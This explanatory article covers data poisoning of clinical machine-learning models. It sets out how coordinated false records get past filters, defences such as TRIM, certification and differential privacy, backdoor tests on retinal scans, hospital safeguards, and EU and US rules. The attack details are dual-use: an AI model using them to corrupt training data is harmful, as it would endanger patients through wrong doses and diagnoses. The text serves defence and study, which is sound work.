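The filters stopped every existing attack the researchers tried, but none of those attacks was designed to evade them. When the researchers designed attacks that were, adding 3% false records raised a spam detector's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

The attacks work because the adversary can coordinate the false records. A nearest-neighbour filter accepts a tight group of false records because each has the others close by. Tight grouping is less effective against a filter based on class averages, but the adversary can keep every false record within that filter's boundary. Searching for records that the model fits poorly fails when the false records have already shifted the model towards them.

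Koh and colleagues assumed the attacker knew all of the clean data, the test data and the defence. They studied only automatic filters, so a person might still have found some of the false records strange. A targeted attack needs to do much less damage than these attacks did, so it should be easier to get past the same filters.

Another kind of filter, called reject on negative impact (RONI), judges each record by its effect on the model. It trains the model with and without the record, and discards the record if including it makes predictions on a small check set much worse. This has worked against spam, where one message stuffed with dictionary words can do visible harm. It works badly when each false record does only a little harm. When Jagielski and colleagues tried RONI against their attack on a model of house prices, the error was 18% higher than with no defence. The check set can also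 contain false records.

### Fitting the records that agree

The TRIM algorithm, which Jagielski's group proposed for linear regression, looks for the false records and fits the model at the same time. The analyst has to specify how many records are false. If one of 21 records is false, for example, TRIM picks 20 at random and fits a line to them. It then measures how far each of the 21 records lies from that line, keeps the 20 closest, and fits a new line. It repeats this until the error stops changing.

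In the dosing example with one invented 130 kg patient, the first line TRIM fits is usually 14 or 15 mg away from that patient's dose and no more than 6 mg away from any real patient's. TRIM therefore drops the invented patient and recovers the true line.

Three copies of the invented patient are much harder to remove. When all three are in the data, the fitted line passes within 8 mg of them, closer than it comes to the heaviest real patients. TRIM then discards three real patients, usually the ones at 90 kg, keeps all three copies and stops with a slope of about −0.1 instead of 0.3. This happens in nearly two-thirds of random starts. The other starts nearly always lead to the true line, so the analyst should run TRIM several times and keep the fit with the smallest error.

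The theoretical guarantee applies only to the best possible selection of records, which TRIM may fail to find. Let $\alpha$ be the number of false records divided by the number of genuine ones. The best selection gives a model whose mean squared error, on at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the genuine records, is at most

$$\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right) \times \text{the error of a model fitted to clean data}$$

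For $\alpha$ = 20%, the factor is 1.25. The bound holds whatever the false records contain, but it does not cover the other 20% of genuine patients. A model could satisfy the bound and still give dangerous doses to everyone in a group that makes up 1% of the clinic's patients.

In the experiments, TRIM did much better than its guarantee. On data about warfarin doses, loans and house prices, its error stayed within 1% of an unpoisoned model's, and it ran in about 0.02 seconds. Two older methods for handling outliers did badly on the house prices. Huber regression, which reduces the penalty for large errors, more than tripled the error compared with no defence. RANSAC, which fits models to random subsets of the data and looks for one that matches most records, left the error at 4.7 times that of an unpoisoned model. Both methods are designed for records that are bad by accident, whereas the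 attack's false records were deliberately close to real ones.

These results depend on the share of false records that TRIM is set to assume. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* tested shares from 0% to 10%. When the share was too low, false records remained in the data, and when it was too high, TRIM removed genuine ones. Both mistakes increased the error.

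### Shifts spread over many measurements

An adversary can also spread a large shift over many variables. Suppose, for simplicity, that each patient has 100 unrelated laboratory measurements, scaled so that honest values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The adversary falsifies 5% of the records, setting every measurement in them to 2. No single value looks odd. Each average moves by only 0.1, but across all 100 measurements the combined distance from the truth is $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$. Using the median of each measurement instead reduces this distance only to about 0.7, and the error still grows with the number of measurements.

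The false records stand out when each patient's measurements are added up and divided by 10. The result has a variance of 1 across genuine records, but it is 20 in every false record, which raises the variance across the poisoned file to about 20. Filtering algorithms for high-dimensional data search for the combination of measurements with the largest variance. If that variance is higher than genuine data should produce, the algorithm removes or down-weights the records with the most extreme values for that combination, then searches again. Once no combination varies too much, the remaining false records cannot move the average far, however many measurements there are.

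According to *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination* (2024), efficient algorithms now achieve the best possible guarantee for estimating a mean, some in time nearly proportional to the size of the data. The paper also proves that an optimal method against an adversary yields one that is optimal for data with frequent extreme values. A hospital that analyses costs or lengths of stay could therefore benefit from a robust method even if nobody poisons its data.

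Researchers have extended such guarantees beyond averages. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) studies models that work like a clinical checklist, in which each yes-or-no item adds or subtracts points and the total decides the answer. It assumes an attacker who can choose any records, up to a fixed share, and replace them with anything.

Filtering requires the analyst to know roughly how unpoisoned data vary. Real laboratory measurements rise and fall together, so a large variance in some combination of them may reflect a disease rather than poisoning. If 5% of patients have kidney failure, many of their results will be abnormal in the same way, and a filter designed for unrelated measurements could remove these patients from the data.

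### Robust learning of Bayesian networks

The robust learner that Cheng and colleagues designed for Bayesian networks uses the same idea. For a given graph, it treats the network's conditional probabilities as a long list of averages, which it estimates together. A faster version, in *Robust Learning of Fixed-Structure Bayesian Networks in Nearly-Linear Time* (2021), has this error bound:

$$d_{TV}(P, Q) \le C\,\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}}{\sqrt{a\,c}}$$

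The left side is the largest difference between the probabilities that the true network $P$ and the learned network $Q$ assign to any event. On the right, $\varepsilon$ is the contamination fraction and $C$ is a constant. The symbol $a$ is the probability of the rarest combination of values among any variable's direct causes, and every conditional probability must lie between $c$ and $1-c$.

The bound does not apply to the Chest Clinic network, because tuberculosis and lung cancer completely determine E, which makes $c$ zero. It would be weak even for travel and tuberculosis alone. Only 1% of patients have visited Asia, and 1% of the others have tuberculosis, so $a$ and $c$ are both 0.01 and the bound is 100 times its numerator. With one record in 1,000 corrupted, it is $0.26\,C$, which is little use for a disease that affects 1% of patients. Rare exposures and rare diseases weaken the guarantee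 for the same reason that they make links easy to attack.

Learning the graph is harder than learning its probabilities, because a small error in a probability may not matter but a link is either present or absent. In the earlier example, five of 100 visitors to Asia had tuberculosis. If travel made no difference, about one would have it, and an adversary could produce the same file by falsifying four records. No algorithm that has to tolerate four false records can distinguish a clinic where travel raises the risk from one where the extra cases were falsified. Any guarantee for the graph therefore depends on assuming that every real link is too strong for the permitted number of false records to imitate or hide.

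Cheng and colleagues called the case of an unknown directed graph a "challenging open problem". Several later results cover undirected graphs, whose links have no direction. *Chow-Liu++* (2021) learns tree-shaped networks of two-valued variables, and its predictions about small groups of variables stay close to the best possible even when an adversary corrupts a fraction of the data. *Outlier-Robust Learning of Ising Models Under Dobrushin's Condition* (2021) covers networks that need not be trees, provided the variables influence each other weakly.

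*Robust Latent Variable Graphical Models* (Peng and Shen, 2026) gives the strongest recent result. For normally distributed measurements with some unobserved causes, its method finds every sufficiently strong link and adds no false ones, even when a small share of the records are arbitrary. The proof requires the number of patients to grow with the square of the number of variables. The method doesn't identify the direction of a link, so a doctor could learn that a drug and a symptom are linked but not which affects the other.

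For directed graphs, Grzegorczyk (2026), in *A Robust BGe Score for Gaussian Bayesian Network Structure Learning*, gives each patient a weight and estimates the weights together with the graph. In one version, for known averages and covariances, a patient's expected weight is

$$\frac{\nu + n}{\nu + \delta}$$

where $n$ is the number of variables, $\delta$ measures how unusual the patient's combination of values is, and a smaller $\nu$ makes the method more suspicious. With eight variables and $\nu = 5$, a typical patient has a $\delta$ of about 8 and a weight of 1. A very unusual patient with a $\delta$ of 60 has a weight of 0.2.

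In simulations, the weights made the learned graphs more accurate when the data contained outliers. Grzegorczyk proves that graphs in the same Markov equivalence class still receive equal scores, but gives no bound on what an adversary could do. The weights would probably not stop an attack that adds ordinary-looking patients, such as the breathless smokers in the 2018 experiments, because those patients would keep nearly full weight. A clinic can now choose among methods with proofs for learning the skeleton, though each proof relies on strict assumptions. The evidence that arrows can be learned robustly is mostly experimental.

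### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Certification checks whether any attack within a set poisoning budget could change a given prediction. One method divides the records into separate parts, trains a model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. A false record can affect only the model trained on its part.

Suppose 100 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote on an X-ray, and 80 choose pneumonia while 20 choose heart failure. An adversary would have to switch 30 votes to produce a tie, which means tampering with at least one record in each of 30 parts. The prediction is therefore safe against any 29 added, altered or withheld records, provided that changing one record doesn't move the others to different parts. If the vote were 52 to 48, the prediction would be guaranteed safe against only one such change.

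Splitting the training data among many models leaves each with little data. If 10,000 records include 300 patients with a rare disease and are split among 100 models, each model trains on about three of those patients. A clinic could use fewer models, but the number of poisoned records the defence is guaranteed to withstand is always less than half the number of models. In one experiment on handwritten digits, training 3,000 models took about 20 hours.

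### Differential privacy

A training method with differential privacy adds random noise so that no single record has much effect on the outcome. Researchers developed it to protect the people in the data, but the same property limits poisoning. For any two data sets $A$ and $B$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results, the training method $M$ must satisfy

$$P(M(A) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(B) \in S) + \delta$$

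Here $\varepsilon$ measures how much one record may matter, not the contamination fraction, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure.

When $\delta$ is zero, changing $k$ records can multiply the probability of any result by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and training on clean data has a 1% chance of producing a model that recommends a harmful drug. Ten false records could raise that chance to at most 2.7%, and 30 to at most 20%. For 50 records, the upper bound exceeds 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

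A smaller $\varepsilon$ would protect against more poisoned records but requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate. The noise can also have discriminatory effects, according to earlier work cited in *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025). This is a particular concern for small groups of patients, whose records may be too few to outweigh the noise.

### Following every possible training run

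Abstract Gradient Training, which the same paper introduces, certifies a single model without splitting the data. Most models train in small steps, and at each step the algorithm takes a batch of records, calculates how each record would change the model's parameters, and applies the average change. Abstract Gradient Training also calculates the lowest and highest values each parameter could have if an adversary poisoned the batch within the budget, and carries these ranges forward to the next step. If every model within the final ranges gives the same prediction for a patient, no attack within the budget could have changed that prediction.

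For example, suppose each record in a batch of 6,000 can push a parameter by at most one unit in either direction. An adversary who replaces 600 records can shift the average push by at most $2 \times 600/6{,}000 = 0.2$ units in that step. For a fixed number of false records, larger batches reduce this shift and tighten the ranges, while more steps can widen them.

In one test, a model learned to classify retinal scans as normal or abnormal. It had already trained on every category except drusen, which are deposits under the retina, and then trained on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them showing drusen. The test measured certified accuracy, the share of test scans that no permitted attack could make the model get wrong. Certified accuracy fell to the model's accuracy before the extra training once the adversary could mislabel about 600 scans per batch, a fifth of those with drusen. Below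 that number, a hospital could be sure that the extra training had helped.

The certificate was weaker against other attacks. When the adversary could make small changes to the images instead of the labels, about 500 scans were enough. In a backdoor version of the test, certified accuracy on altered scans fell below 50% even when the adversary did no poisoning and could change the image only very slightly.

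The guarantee applies only when the order of the records, the starting parameters and the training settings are fixed. The ranges are also wider than necessary, because they are calculated as if the adversary could do the worst possible thing to every parameter at once. In a small example with 128 records and one wrong label, the quick calculation took 2.2 seconds and an exact calculation took 54 minutes, but the quick calculation's ranges were 22 times as wide in total.

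On handwritten digits, the voting method gave stronger guarantees than Abstract Gradient Training in every test, but it took 20 hours rather than seconds. Sosnin and colleagues report that training with the quick version usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. The retinal scans seem to be an exception. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, gives 0.96 seconds per step with certification and 0.10 without.

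*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) calculates the worst possible attack exactly by writing the whole of training as one optimisation problem. With 100 artificial records and a simple linear model, the software could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attack was limited to five or fewer wrong labels. When more were allowed, it still produced a valid limit on the damage, though not the tightest one. The quicker methods could guarantee only 0% accuracy on the same small data sets, so the exact calculation is useful where data are scarce, but it is far too slow for most clinical models.

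A certificate shows that the prediction would stay the same if anyone changed up to a set number of records in the current data set. It does not show that the data are clean or that the prediction is correct. If someone has already changed more records than the limit, a certified prediction may be wrong. The attacks that hid between 5% and 40% of a column's values would exceed many of these limits.

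### What no learner can avoid

Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, prove a limit that applies to every learning method. Their adversary sees the training data, the patient whose prediction it wants to spoil and that patient's true outcome, and can then alter a share $\eta$ of the records. Apart from logarithmic factors, the best learner's error exceeds that of the best available model by an amount of order

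$$\sqrt{d\,\eta}$$

where $d$ measures how flexible the models are. It is the largest number of patients whose outcomes the models could fit in every possible combination. For a linear model with nine predictors, $d$ is 10. If the adversary alters one record in 1,000, the formula gives 0.1, or ten percentage points before constants. More data do not remove this error, because $\eta$ is a share of the records.

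The proof begins with a simple case in which a model predicts whether a treatment will help the next patient, using only the rate at which it helped earlier ones, and the adversary can alter 1% of the records. A sensible model will usually predict "no" if the treatment helped 40% of patients and "yes" if it helped 60%. Between those rates, its chance of predicting "yes" has to rise from near zero to near one.

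The adversary can alter 1% of the records to make the success rate look one point higher or lower, a range of two points. Ten such ranges fit between 40% and 60%, so in at least one of them the model's chance of predicting "yes" rises by about ten points. If the true rate is in that range, an adversary who knows the next patient's outcome can make the model noticeably more likely to be wrong.

A model that always predicts the majority outcome does much worse. If the treatment helps half of all patients, a sample of 10,000 will usually contain between 4,900 and 5,100 who were helped. By altering about 100 records, the adversary can nearly always choose which outcome is the majority, and so make nearly every prediction wrong, whereas tossing a coin would be right half the time. Earlier work showed that any learner that doesn't use randomness has this weakness when no model fits the data perfectly.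 Chornomaz and colleagues avoid it by choosing a model at random, with better-fitting models more likely to be chosen. This resembles a standard technique in differential privacy, and it works even if the adversary can see the random numbers.

With randomness, training twice on the same records could give the same patient two different recommendations, which is awkward in a clinic. The result also describes a worst case, in which an adversary already knows one patient's outcome and can tailor an attack to that patient. The proof relies on cases where the evidence is almost evenly balanced. When one model can predict every outcome perfectly, the unavoidable error is only of order $d\eta$, or about one point in the example with nine predictors. But medical outcomes are rarely so predictable, and doctors are most likely to consult a model about borderline patients.

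### Rare patients and the assumed limit

Most of these defences limit the influence of a few unusual records, so they can also hide what happens to real patients who are unusual. Suppose a new drug has no effect on how long 97% of patients stay in hospital but causes a reaction that keeps the other 3% there for 40 extra days. The mean increase is 1.2 days, but the median increase is zero. An analyst who trims the most extreme 5% of records would also find no effect, because trimming removes every patient the drug harmed.

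Dosing models have a similar problem. Some people need a very low dose of warfarin because of an uncommon genetic variant. If the training data contain only a few such patients, a simple model will fit them badly and TRIM may discard their records as false. The model's average error could then improve while its predictions got worse for the patients most likely to bleed.

The number of genuine patient records a defence removes or discounts depends on the contamination fraction the analyst assumes, which cannot be determined from the data. The guarantee does not apply if the analyst assumes 1% and the adversary controls 3%, but assuming 10% to be safe may lead the defence to remove or discount hundreds of genuine records in a file of 10,000. An analyst can at least fit the model under several assumed fractions and see where the recommendation changes. If it changes when the method discards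 only 1% of the records, someone should check those patients' charts before deciding whether to exclude them.

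## What can the institutions that supply and use the data do?

Statistical defences work on the file the analyst receives. A hospital can also protect records before they reach that file, and make it possible to undo a bad retraining. For example, when a pathologist at the chest clinic diagnoses a smoker with lung cancer, the diagnosis passes from the laboratory to the patient's record, then into a research extract and then into a training file, perhaps at another institution. Someone could change or remove it at any of these steps.

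### When staff create a record

Everyone who enters data should have their own account, which lets them change only what their job requires. This keeps outsiders from entering data and links every entry to a name. It does little against an employee who falsifies records under their own name, which Abtahi considers the main threat, or against a healthy person who gives an honest doctor a false medical history.

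If a hospital requires a second person to approve any change to a final diagnosis, an insider will find it harder to poison the data. Under this rule, a clerk who wanted to reclassify the three patients behind the Chest Clinic's travel arrow would have needed either an accomplice or reviewers who approved all three changes without checking them. The rule does not help if the first diagnosis entered is false.

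The laboratory's system should sign the diagnosis as soon as the pathologist finalises it. If the hospital signs records only when a data manager exports them for research, the signatures will be valid even on records the manager altered beforehand.

### Making omissions visible

Signatures don't protect against someone withholding records, but numbering can help. If the laboratory numbers its results in sequence and sends the analyst a signed count, the analyst can look for gaps. In the earlier example, where someone withheld the records of 22 ill smokers, 22 numbers would be missing. The laboratory can also list which fields it filled in, so that the analyst can tell a diagnosis someone later erased from a test no doctor ordered. Numbering can't reveal a result that never existed, for example because someone cancelled the test.

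The hospital also needs a log of changes and deletions that shows who made each one and why. To stop an adversary from quietly editing the log, the software can store in each entry a short code, called a hash, calculated from the contents of the previous entry. If someone alters an old entry, its hash will no longer match the one stored in the next entry. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate all the later hashes, so the hospital should regularly send the latest hash to an outside body.

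Even a complete log does not show which corrections are honest. Suppose honest corrections change "ill" to "healthy" about as often as the reverse. If all 12 of a clerk's corrections change "ill" to "healthy", the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 4,096, and someone should check the charts. With three corrections the probability is 1 in 8, so the attack on the travel arrow would not stand out.

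### Limits on each source, and a protected reference set

A network of hospitals can limit how many records each source contributes, so that one compromised clinic or vendor cannot supply too much of the data. Limits do not stop an adversary who withholds records. In Kim's simulations, where the adversary could use every site, they reduced the damage by only 9% after refitting. A specialist centre that supplies 2% of a registry's patients can also stay under a limit on total records while supplying 60% of the patients with a rare cancer. Discarding some of the centre's records would lose patients that no other hospital can replace, so checking a sample of its charts may be better.

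A protected reference dataset contains patient records that staff have checked against the original evidence, such as biopsy slides. It prevents an adversary from poisoning the test data along with the training data. In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA, the US medical device regulator, asks manufacturers whether their test data are independent of the training data and were kept away from the model's developers. To protect against poisoning, a hospital should also keep the reference set away from the people who enter and export routine records.

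A random sample of 1,000 reference patients would include only about ten from a group that makes up 1% of the clinic's patients. Choosing 50 patients from each of 20 groups requires the same number of charts, and would clearly show a fall in accuracy from 90% to 40% in any one group. Checking the charts would take 250 hours at 15 minutes each.

The reference set is less useful for checking a learned graph. About 60% of random samples of 1,000 Chest Clinic patients would contain nobody who had both visited Asia and caught tuberculosis, so they would provide almost no evidence about the arrow between the two. A reference set also won't expose a backdoor unless one of its records contains the trigger.

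### Before and after retraining

Before a retrained model goes into use, someone who did not prepare its training data should compare the model with the old one on the reference patients and examine every important change in its conclusions. This can catch an abrupt attack, but a gradual one may pass if reviewers compare each version only with the previous one. Suppose the hospital accepts any new version that loses less than one percentage point of accuracy. Five successive versions could each lose 0.8 points and pass, even though the model had lost four points overall. Reviewers should also compare each version with a fixed older one.

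The hospital should save every version of the model with its exact training data, code and settings. If staff discover that the model has learned a false conclusion, they can test earlier versions to find out when it first appeared. With 52 weekly versions, they can start in the middle and keep halving the range, which takes at most six tests if the fault persisted once it appeared. Restoring an earlier version protects future patients, but the next refit will bring the fault back unless staff also correct the training records. If the poisoning began before the oldest saved version, the hospital has no clean model to restore.

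Once the model is in use, the hospital should monitor outcomes separately for each group of patients. This can reveal harm from any kind of attack, including attacks that earlier checks missed. The best outcomes to monitor are those that staff record independently of the model, such as biopsy results. Using them avoids the feedback loop that *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes, in which a model's outputs influence the data it later receives.

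Monitoring small groups is slow, however. Suppose 200 patients with a certain genetic variant take a blood thinner, and 3% of them normally have a serious bleed each year. If a poisoned dosing model doubles that rate, the expected number of bleeds rises from 6 to 12 a year. An alarm that goes off at 12 bleeds would catch this in the first year only about half the time. A hospital monitoring 20 such groups would also get at least one false alarm in about one year out of three. Doctors' reports can't replace monitoring, since only two of the 225 physicians in the neurocritical care trial suspected that they were being systematically steered.

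### When privacy makes inspection harder

Most of these safeguards require someone to look at patients' records, and privacy law restricts who may see them. An auditor has to know who the patient is to check a suspicious diagnosis against the chart, but hospitals usually remove names before sharing data. Removing names also makes it harder to notice when several hospitals have supplied the same invented patient.

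The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gives companies and hospitals a narrow permission to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias in an AI system. They may do so only if other data would not be good enough. They may not pass the data to anyone else, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. A hospital might be able to use this permission to investigate poisoning that harms one ethnic group. But the permission would not allow it to send the records to an outside auditor, and deleting them could destroy evidence.

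Patients can sometimes require a hospital to delete their data, so an adversary could withhold chosen records by falsely claiming that patients had asked for their deletion. A log can record the date of each request and a coded identifier, without medical details, so that an auditor can confirm the request was real.

In federated learning, protecting patients' privacy conflicts more directly with detecting poisoning. The changes that each hospital sends to the central server can reveal facts about patients, so some systems hide them with secure aggregation. Suppose three hospitals propose changing one of the model's parameters by 2, 3 and −20, the last because of poisoning. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its change and the other subtracts. If these numbers are 40, 15 and 30, the hospitals might send 27, −67 and 25. The server adds these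 and gets −15, the correct total, but its operator can't tell which hospital proposed −20.

The FDA draft lists a related technique, secure multi-party computation, among possible controls against forged data. This technique lets hospitals train a model together without revealing their data to each other, but it does not check whether the data are true.

Hospitals can ease the conflict by each running the same audit program on their own records and sharing only totals, such as the number of missing diagnoses in each patient group. A dishonest hospital could falsify its totals, so an auditor should sometimes check a random sample of charts on site. Cryptographic proofs can also show that a hidden change is within a set limit without revealing its value. With a limit of 5, the dishonest hospital in the example could not have sent −20, but it could still have sent −5 in every round of training.

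### What the law requires in late 2026

No official text discussed here requires a specific test for poisoning. The EU's AI Act comes closest because its binding rules mention data poisoning. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on their training data. It doesn't specify which measures are enough or how many poisoned records a system should withstand.

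Article 15 also requires systems to resist "unauthorised third parties" who exploit their vulnerabilities. A technician who falsifies records while doing their normal work may be neither unauthorised nor a third party. The article's sentence on data poisoning does not use this phrase, so it may still cover insiders.

Article 15 does not yet apply to medical devices. Under the July regulation, it will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. These products include most AI-enabled medical devices, according to Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*. The European Commission had proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act, but the law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that the EU's member states and Parliament agreed in May 2026 to keep them fully within it.

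Even then, a system already on the market by that date will have to comply only if its design later changes significantly. It is unclear whether refitting the same model on new records would count as such a change, even though refitting can introduce new poisoned data. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The Commission can also limit Article 15 where the law on medical devices already gives equal protection, and that law may change. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the Parliament was due to vote in December 2026 on simplifying it.

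Technical standards may eventually specify a test. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the official standards for high-risk systems had been published, and that one covers quality management. For now, companies have to rely on general suggestions such as those in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, which lists penetration tests and vulnerability scans as examples of security evidence.

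The US FDA's draft guidance, published in January 2025, lists data poisoning as a risk and suggests authenticating data, checking hashes and looking for anomalies. Blue Goat Cyber, a security company, still described it as a draft in October 2026. A model poisoned by an insider could pass both of the draft's minimum security tests, which are penetration testing (trying to break in) and fuzz testing (feeding the device malformed inputs).

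The FDA's separate guidance on cybersecurity, first published in its current form in 2023, is final but also consists of recommendations. The binding rule behind it, section 524B of the main US law on drugs and devices, requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to plan for security weaknesses, but does not mention poisoning. Even non-binding advice can affect whether a device reaches the market. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, reports a dramatic increase in the agency's security questions about AI devices, including some about data poisoning.

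NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks and *AI Data Security* are both voluntary guidance. Agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, published *AI Data Security* in May 2025. It recommends many of the safeguards described above, including digital signatures, hashes and a signed record of where data came from and how they changed.

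A hospital's learned graph or a treatment-effect estimate in a research paper is usually not a medical device, so device rules would not apply to it. US law also excludes some decision-support software if, among other conditions, doctors can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. Their review offers little protection when that basis is an estimate from poisoned records.

### Does anyone have to report suspected poisoning?

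None of these texts requires a report on suspicion of poisoning alone. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, but for medical devices this covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page. A model poisoned to give worse diagnoses to one ethnic group might count as such a breach. Draft guidelines from the European Commission (2025) confirm that the Act does not require companies to report incidents that are not serious.

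The EU's device law covers other harm, requiring manufacturers to report a malfunction that led, or might have led, to death or a serious decline in health. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Hospitals there must report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device, but not malfunctions. A US hospital that found poisoned records before anyone was hurt would not have to tell the FDA under these rules.

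When an incident qualifies under the AI Act, the company must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation. A hasty rollback that overwrites the poisoned model could break this rule, which is another reason to save every version. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the draft guidelines would also expect a hospital to tell the system's provider within 24 hours of identifying a serious incident.

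European privacy law may require an organisation to report data poisoning when the AI Act does not. If a security failure leads to the unlawful alteration or loss of personal data, the organisation must normally report the breach to the regulator within 72 hours, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Changing real patients' diagnoses could therefore be reportable even before a model uses them. Adding invented patients probably would not be, because their records describe no real person.
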